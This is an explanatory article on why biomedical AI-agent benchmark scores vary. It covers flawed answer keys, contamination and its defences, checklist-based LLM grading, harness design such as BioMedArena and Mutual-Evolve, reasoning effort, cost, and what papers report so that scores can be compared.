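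After the revisions, GPT-5.2 did better on the revised questions than on the whole exam. The selection rule would produce this result, since many of those questions had probably survived because of a wrong key rather than their difficulty. But Zhai and colleagues also used models to flag suspect questions and suggest repairs, which may have moved some keys towards the answers that models tend to give.

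Faulty answer keys seem to distort agents' scores more than their ranking. The four agents in Phylo's test ranked in the same order on both versions of BixBench. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents that work through a command line. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking of 19 agents. A flawed benchmark may therefore be adequate for choosing between two agents if the gap between them is large, but it could badly mislead a company that wants to know how often an agent will be right.

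### When the answers leak

A benchmark is contaminated when a model has had access to its questions or answers, either in training data or through a search during the test. Contamination can raise a score without any improvement in ability. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes a dispute over a paper in which general models did better than specialist medical tools on popular benchmarks of medical questions. OpenEvidence, which makes one of those tools, objected that the benchmarks were contaminated.

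An agent with web access may find the answers even if its underlying model was not trained on them. The public record for each question in the verified BixBench subset names the related paper. The download includes a notebook with the completed reference analysis, so a tester who copied the whole download into the agent's workspace would give the agent the solution.

Benchmark makers have several defences:

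- **A canary string.** The verified subset includes this unique piece of text, which developers can search for to keep the file out of their training data. It doesn't help if somebody copies the questions without it.
- **Private questions.** Phan and colleagues held back some of their questions. A model that does much better on the public questions than on similar private ones has probably seen the public ones.
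- **New questions.** DBench-Bio adds questions every month, but they become old as new models appear.
- **Blocked pages.** SciConBench's block on pages with the expert answers works only if its makers know where the copies are.

Another check is to run a model without tools or data and see whether it can still answer. A high score is a warning, but it doesn't identify the cause. For example, the no-tool scores on LABBench2's literature questions are puzzling.

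### Grading questions that nobody has answered

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) avoids leaked answers by using 12,553 biomedical questions that researchers haven't settled, drawn from papers, trial registries and the research priorities of health organisations. An agent can search ten biomedical databases before it answers, and it is graded on how well it uses the evidence and admits what is unknown.

A language model first writes a checklist of five to eight criteria for each question, and Jeong then freezes it so that every judge uses the same one. A criterion may require the answer to mention a key fact, acknowledge a gap, support a claim with real evidence or avoid a certain error. Each has a weight *w* from 1 to 3. The judge gives it a value *v* of 1 if the answer meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't:

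Score = Σ(*w* × *v*) / Σ*w*

An agent solves a question if it scores at least 0.5. One question asks whether treatments that target the glymphatic system, which clears waste from the brain, can prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. This shortened example uses three of that question's real criteria and a typical fourth. The weights and grades are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Value | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
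| Mention the positioning of AQP4, a water channel in brain cells, as a target | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Acknowledge that no such treatment has entered an Alzheimer's trial | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Support its claims with real evidence | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Avoid claiming that any such treatment is proven | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The score is 6/10, or 0.6, so the agent would get credit for solving the question without stating that nobody has tested such a treatment in Alzheimer's patients. Raising the threshold or making some criteria compulsory would prevent this.

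The checklist makes grading much more consistent. The rank correlation between LLM judges' scores was 0.35 when they rated answers on general qualities and 0.82 when they used frozen checklists (1 means identical rankings). Jeong hasn't yet compared the judges' scores with those of medical experts, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the scores are correct.

The checklists may also contain errors. The model that writes them is given a reference answer, also written by a model. Nearly all the papers cited in a sample of these reference answers exist, but about 74% of the citations don't support the claim attached to them. Jeong therefore doesn't use the reference answers as a key. But if a false claim passed from a reference answer into a checklist, every judge would grade answers against it.

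Agents also sometimes cite real records that don't support their claims. Of 4,863 citations from three models, only 0.7% pointed to a record that doesn't exist. Among the rest, one model judge rated 15.9% as not supporting the claim, and a judge from another model family rated 10.6% that way. In one case, an agent gave a roughly correct figure for a COVID-19 vaccine's effectiveness but cited an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

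The checklist scores would miss many of these errors, because the judge sees only the answer and the record of tool calls, not the cited papers. This may also help explain why searching made little difference. On the 423 hardest questions, GPT-5.5 solved 59.6% with tools and 55.6% without them, a gap within the margin of error. GLM-5.1 did at least as well without tools as with them, even on the criteria that require real evidence. Jeong audits the citations separately, and adding that result to the checklist score would stop an agent from earning credit for a paper that doesn't support its claim.

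## How much of a score comes from the software around the model

Even with a perfect answer key, the same model can score differently on the same benchmark, because the result also depends on the harness and its settings. On DrugDiscoveryBench, GPT-5.5 solved 45.1% of the tasks in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and 51.6% in mini-SWE-agent, an open-source one. Within Codex, raising the model's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting added about 18 points.

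### What can change while the model stays the same

Tools are the most obvious difference, since a model that can't run code can't analyse a file of gene-activity counts. Prompts matter too. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) tested OpenManus, an open-source agent running on Meta's Llama-4, in simulated consultations where it questioned a patient and then named a disease. Llama-4 alone was right in 51.4% of cases. OpenManus scored 48.1% with its original prompt, 56.5% with a physician-assistant prompt and 60.3% when the prompt further encouraged it to use tools. The agent therefore scored below or above Llama-4 alone depending on its prompt, although even its largest lead wasn't statistically significant.

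Limits on a run can also determine the result. On a set of cases with medical images, GPT-4.1 scored 3.3%, because in 93.3% of cases it reached the limit of 20 exchanges without giving a diagnosis. About half of the diagnoses it did give were correct. Telling it to commit to an answer might have raised its score a great deal without any change in its medical knowledge.

Papers also count attempts differently. Suppose an agent makes three independent attempts at each task, each with a 50% chance of success. It would score about 50% if the paper averages the attempts, 87.5% if one success is enough and 12.5% if all three must succeed.

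### BioMedArena's six layers

Wu and colleagues built BioMedArena so that researchers could change one of these choices and keep the others fixed. It separates an evaluation into six layers:

- Benchmark loading converts questions from 166 benchmarks into a common format.
- Tool exposure makes 75 biomedical tools available to any model.
- Tool selection decides which of those tools the agent sees for a given benchmark.
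- The harness mode sets how the agent works, such as a single round of tool calls or a long loop.
- Context management decides what stays in the text that the model reads as a run gets longer.
- Scoring applies the same rules and the same LLM judge to every model.

To add a new model, a researcher writes a connecting program, often under 100 lines long. Wu and colleagues first used the toolkit to compare harnesses, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model in each one.

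| Harness | What the agent does | BixBench | HLE-Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Answers without tools | 17.1% | 20.8% |
| Function-calling | Uses tools for one round | 28.3% | 27.5% |
| ReAct-style | Alternates reasoning and tool calls until it answers | 34.1% | 32.2% |
| OpenSeeker-style | Splits the question into searches and refines them | 33.1% | 33.6% |
| Self-consistency | Makes several independent runs and takes a majority vote | 35.6% | 35.6% |
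| Light Mutual-Evolve | Runs four solvers that share findings | 42.4% | 41.6% |
| Heavy Mutual-Evolve | Does the same with extended reasoning and every tool | 43.4% | 44.9% |

On BixBench, the score rose 25.3 points between using no tools and using Light Mutual-Evolve. One round of tool use added 11.2 of those points, and an ordinary ReAct-style loop added another 5.8. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from letting the model use tools repeatedly, which most agents already allow.

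The starting score of 17.1% is suspiciously low, because BioMedArena uses a multiple-choice version of BixBench, and random guessing would score 25% if each question had four options. Two open-weight models scored 5.4% without tools. They probably declined many questions, or gave answers that the scoring program couldn't use, because they couldn't see the data. Some of the gain from tools may therefore come from models becoming willing to choose an option.

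### Four solvers and a shared workspace

Majority voting has two weaknesses that Mutual-Evolve, Wu and colleagues' own harness, tries to fix. Independent runs can't use one another's discoveries, and a single run with the right evidence loses to several that make the same mistake. But if the runs share everything from the start, an early wrong guess may mislead them all. Mutual-Evolve therefore delays the sharing:

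1. Four copies of the agent, called solvers, start on the same question with the same tools. They differ only in temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are.
2. They work alone for ten rounds.
3. They can then write notes in a shared workspace with four sections, for errors, useful strategies, tool results, and facts or constraints. They read the workspace every three rounds.
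4. Each solver must use tools in at least ten rounds before it can commit to an answer.
5. When all have finished, each solver reads the whole workspace and confirms or changes its answer.
6. The solvers vote, and the answer with the largest total weight wins.

A solver's weight is

*w* = 1 + *βH*

where *H* is the number of notes it wrote in the workspace and *β* is 0.1. Suppose four solvers attempt the melanoma task, in which the right answer is CDKN2A and a common wrong one is BRCA2. The votes and note counts here are invented.

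| Solver | Answer | Notes (*H*) | Weight (*w*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BRCA2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | BRCA2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | CDKN2A | 6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | CDKN2A | 4 | 1.4 |

CDKN2A wins by 3.0 to 2.3, but an unweighted vote would be a tie. If solver 4 had chosen BRCA2 instead, that answer would have a weight of 3.7, and solver 3 would need 28 notes to outvote the others. With *β* at 0.1, the weighting mostly breaks ties, and a lone correct solver rarely wins. The formula also counts notes whether or not they are correct, so a solver that writes many wrong notes gains influence.

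The ablation fits this reading. Removing the weights lowered the BixBench score by only 2 points and the HLE-Gold score by one question. Removing the private rounds lowered the BixBench score much more, from 42.4% to 32.2%. Independent runs with a plain majority vote scored 35.6%, so sharing from the start was apparently worse than not sharing at all.

Making the software more complex did not always raise the score. Eight solvers scored 40.5%, slightly less than four solvers did. The default harness keeps working notes and summarises older material. Adding a step that replaces old tool results with placeholders lowered the score to 37.1%, perhaps because the agent still needed some of those results.

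But small differences between settings are uncertain. Wu and colleagues say they tuned the method on held-out questions, but they chose its context management using results from these same two benchmarks. The default version also scored highest of 14 versions of Light Mutual-Evolve on both. With 205 questions, a score near 40% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the highest of 14 close scores is probably partly due to chance.

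### One harness, 12 models

Wu and colleagues then ran Light Mutual-Evolve with 12 backbone models on eight benchmarks. On every benchmark, the best result was higher than the best previously published result they had found, by an average of 15.01 points. The table also gives the best score any of the 12 models achieved without tools.

| Benchmark | Earlier best | Best without tools | Best with the harness |
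|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard (health conversations) | 42.8% | 76.2% | 86.0% |
| Medbullets (medical exam questions) | 57.5% | 89.9% | 92.2% |
| ProteinLMBench (protein knowledge) | 62.2% | 70.3% | 77.0% |
| SuperChem (chemistry, text questions) | 63.2% | 62.3% | 72.8% |
| HLE-Gold | 46.8% | 43.0% | 56.4% |
| BixBench | 80.5% | 42.4% | 85.9% |
| LABBench2, seven subsets | 80.0% | 52.1% | 82.3% |
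| MedXpertQA (expert medical questions) | 71.5% | 58.9% | 72.0% |

The 15-point average is a poor measure of the harness's effect because the top three rows supply 77% of it, and in all three a model without tools had already beaten the earlier record. On Medbullets, Claude Opus 4.6 without tools accounts for 32.4 of the 34.7 points. The difference between the last two columns is a better measure. It ranges from 2.3 points on Medbullets to 43.5 on BixBench, and is largest on BixBench and LABBench2, where the agent needs data files or documents.

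The harness raised the score in 95 of the 96 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was Nemotron-3-Super, an open-weight model from Nvidia, whose score on BixBench fell from 13.2% to 10.7%. A drop of five questions out of 205 could be chance, but it is harder to explain by chance why Nemotron gained nothing when the other 11 models gained between 6 and 44 points on the same questions. Nemotron improved on the other seven benchmarks, which suggests that it has particular difficulty analysing data files, as BixBench requires.

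Running all models in the same harness also doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Without tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored between 40.0% and 42.4% on BixBench. In the same harness, they scored 85.9%, 53.7% and 49.8% respectively. But Opus 4.6 led Gemini by 82.3% to 70.9% on LABBench2, so the BixBench gap doesn't show that Gemini is a far better research agent. A model may do badly simply because its tool calls or habits don't suit the harness.

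### Two BixBench scores 36 points apart

On versions of BixBench, Opus 4.6 scored 53.7%, while Kinas and colleagues report 90.0% for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. Phylo's results for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code show why it would be wrong to attribute this difference to progress between the two models.

| | Wu and colleagues | Phylo, full set | Phylo, verified set | Kinas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
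| Model | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
| Harness | Light Mutual-Evolve | Claude Code | Claude Code | Claude Code, with a list of analysis packages |
| Questions | 205 | Full BixBench | 50 rechecked | 50 rechecked |
| Answers | Multiple choice | Open | Open | Open |
| Score | 53.7% | 39.5% | 65.3% | 90.0% |

The change of questions in Phylo's audit accounts for 25.8 points of the gap. Another 24.7 points separate Phylo's verified score from Kinas and colleagues' score. These could come from the newer model, the package list or other differences in how the two groups ran Claude Code, but nobody has published a test that isolates the effect of each. Wu and colleagues' version was probably easier because it was multiple choice, which also helped the agent that bio-xyz tested in both formats. The gap would probably be wider if the formats matched.

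"The full BixBench" could mean either of two sets of questions. FutureHouse, which created the benchmark, announced it with 296 questions in 53 scenarios, while later papers use 205 questions.

### Harness and reasoning effort in DrugDiscoveryBench

Scale Labs kept the tasks, tools and grading the same and ran several models in two harnesses, at each model's highest reasoning setting.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Developer's own harness |
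|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.6% ± 4.3 | 45.1% ± 4.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% ± 2.1 | 50.0% ± 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.8% ± 1.4 | 45.1% ± 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3% ± 0.7 | 24.0% ± 0.7 |

Scale Labs emphasises GPT-5.5's gap of 6.5 points, but that gap is uncertain. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the three runs, the standard error of the difference is about 3.8 points, so the gap is only 1.7 times its standard error. Sonnet 4.6's gap of 7.3 points is much more certain because its scores barely varied between runs. For the other two models, the choice made no clear difference.

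Other accounts of the same benchmark give larger effects. Phylo reports a rise from 40.6% to 51.6% for GPT-5.5 and from 24.4% to 37.8% for GLM 5.2, and Siegel mentions gains of up to 17 points. Scale Labs tested six harnesses, so the larger figures probably come from comparing the best with the worst. These figures show how much an unsuitable harness can lower a model's score, but a user who switches between two reasonable harnesses should expect a smaller difference.

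Reasoning effort had a larger and more consistent effect. According to the abstract of Scale Labs' paper, GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 27.6%, 39.8% and 43.9% at its low, medium and highest settings. (The leaderboard gives 45.1% for the highest setting, a difference of three attempts out of 246.) Most of the gain came between low and medium. Opus 4.8 rose from 29.3% to at least 45.1%. Both models used four to five times as many output tokens at the highest setting. At low effort, GPT-5.5 would drop from first place to about level with Opus 4.6, which was near the bottom.

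The best harness can also depend on the kind of task. LatchBio's *Why An Open Source Harness Outperforms Claude Code On Frontier Biology Tasks* reports that the simple Pi harness beat Claude Code by 4.6 points on TxBench-PP, which has short tasks, but lost to it by 4.8 points with the same model on ScBench-Long, which has longer ones. Gaps of this size could be partly chance, but they are a reason not to choose a harness based on one benchmark.

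### What the better harnesses do differently

In *DrugCoding*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in four harnesses on 1,250 conversations in which a user makes successive requests for drug-discovery calculations. An agent passes a conversation only if every tool call and argument matches the reference. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 81.2% of conversations in Kimi's harness, 83.5% in Codex, 84.0% in Claude Code and 98.4% in the team's own harness, DrugCoding. Kimi K3 passed at least 96.8% in all four, so some models depend on the harness much more than others.

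Many failures came from copying errors. A SMILES string represents a molecule as a line of text. In one case, two agents added two characters to a 44-character string, which made the call wrong. DrugCoding stores the molecules and passes references to them, so the model doesn't have to retype them. In the three commercial harnesses, another 22% to 41% of failures were crashes or output that the scoring program couldn't read. Hu and colleagues had to adapt those harnesses to the test, so some of DrugCoding's lead may reflect how well the adaptations worked.

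DrugCoding also divides the work among several specialised agents, but this contributed little to the score. The multi-agent version averaged 97.35% and a single-agent version 96.79%. Four models did better with several agents and three did worse. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 6.2 points, while the other six models lost 0.4 points on average.

### What the extra points cost

Mutual-Evolve needs at least 40 rounds of tool use per question, ten for each of its four solvers, compared with one in the function-calling harness. In Akyürek and colleagues' pilot of DrugDiscoveryBench, each task cost about $1 to $1.40 in model fees. At that price, three runs of all 82 tasks would cost roughly $250 to $340 for each model and setting, which helps explain why few papers report many repeats.

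A higher score may also not justify the extra computation. In Liu and colleagues' simulated consultations, the best version of OpenManus made 8.9 more correct diagnoses per 100 cases than Llama-4, but used about 12 times as many tokens and took twice as long. That is about 1.7 million extra tokens for each additional correct diagnosis. On a set of hard medical questions, the score rose from 23.2% to 30.3%, a statistically significant gain, but OpenManus used about 106 times as many tokens and took 20 seconds per question instead of less than a tenth of a second. These models are now old, and newer ones may make better use of the extra steps.

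A well-designed harness can both raise quality and reduce token use. In *El Agente Fármaco*, Müller, Vakili and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol in three set-ups on 22 drug-discovery tasks, with three runs of each. The first set-up was their own agent, Fármaco, which keeps molecules and results in a database and shows the model only a summary unless it requests details. The second was the same agent with ordinary tool calls, and the third was Codex. An LLM judge scored each result out of 10 and decided whether an expert would accept it.

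| | Fármaco | Plain tool calls | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 8.67 | 8.30 | 8.41 |
| Judged acceptable | 76.3% | 62.1% | 61.6% |
| Median tokens | 176,523 | 234,014 | 566,426 |
| Median model cost | $0.195 | $0.150 | $0.296 |
| Median time | 243 seconds | 154 seconds | 210 seconds |

The mean scores have overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference in quality is uncertain. Token counts are a poor guide to cost. Codex used more than three times as many tokens as Fármaco but cost only about 1.5 times as much, partly because providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed. The cost per acceptable result was about $0.26 for Fármaco, $0.24 for plain tool calls and $0.48 for Codex, so Fármaco's higher acceptance rate roughly offset its extra cost over plain tool calls.

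The database was most useful for large tables. In a longer project on a bacterial enzyme, selecting 50 compounds from 1,521 cost $0.78 with the database and $2.03 without it. A search for similar molecules, which involved many small steps, cost $3.76 with it and $1.09 without. Müller and colleagues ran each version of this project only once. The agent also chose a cheaper docking procedure in the version without the database, so the second comparison is less fair than the first.

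### What two comparable scores need to share

For a reader to compare two scores, each paper has to state:

- the exact model and its reasoning setting
- the harness and its version, with the prompts, tools, software packages and internet access
- how the harness shortens or stores earlier work
- which version of the benchmark it used, how many questions, and whether the answers were open or multiple choice
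- the grader, including the judge model
- the number of runs, how the paper combined them and how much they varied
- the limits on time, steps and tokens, and the cost per task
- how it counted refusals, crashes and unfinished runs

The last item can change a result by several points. In the DrugDiscoveryBench pilot, Claude Code averaged 46% on the 61 tasks it did not refuse. Counting its five refusals as zero, as the full benchmark does, would have lowered its average to about 42.5%.

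Few papers will match on every item, so the safest comparison is to rerun the older model in the new set-up. It also helps to test each model in both a common harness and its developer's own, as Scale Labs does. The common harness keeps the software constant, and comparing the two results shows whether it put the model at a disadvantage.
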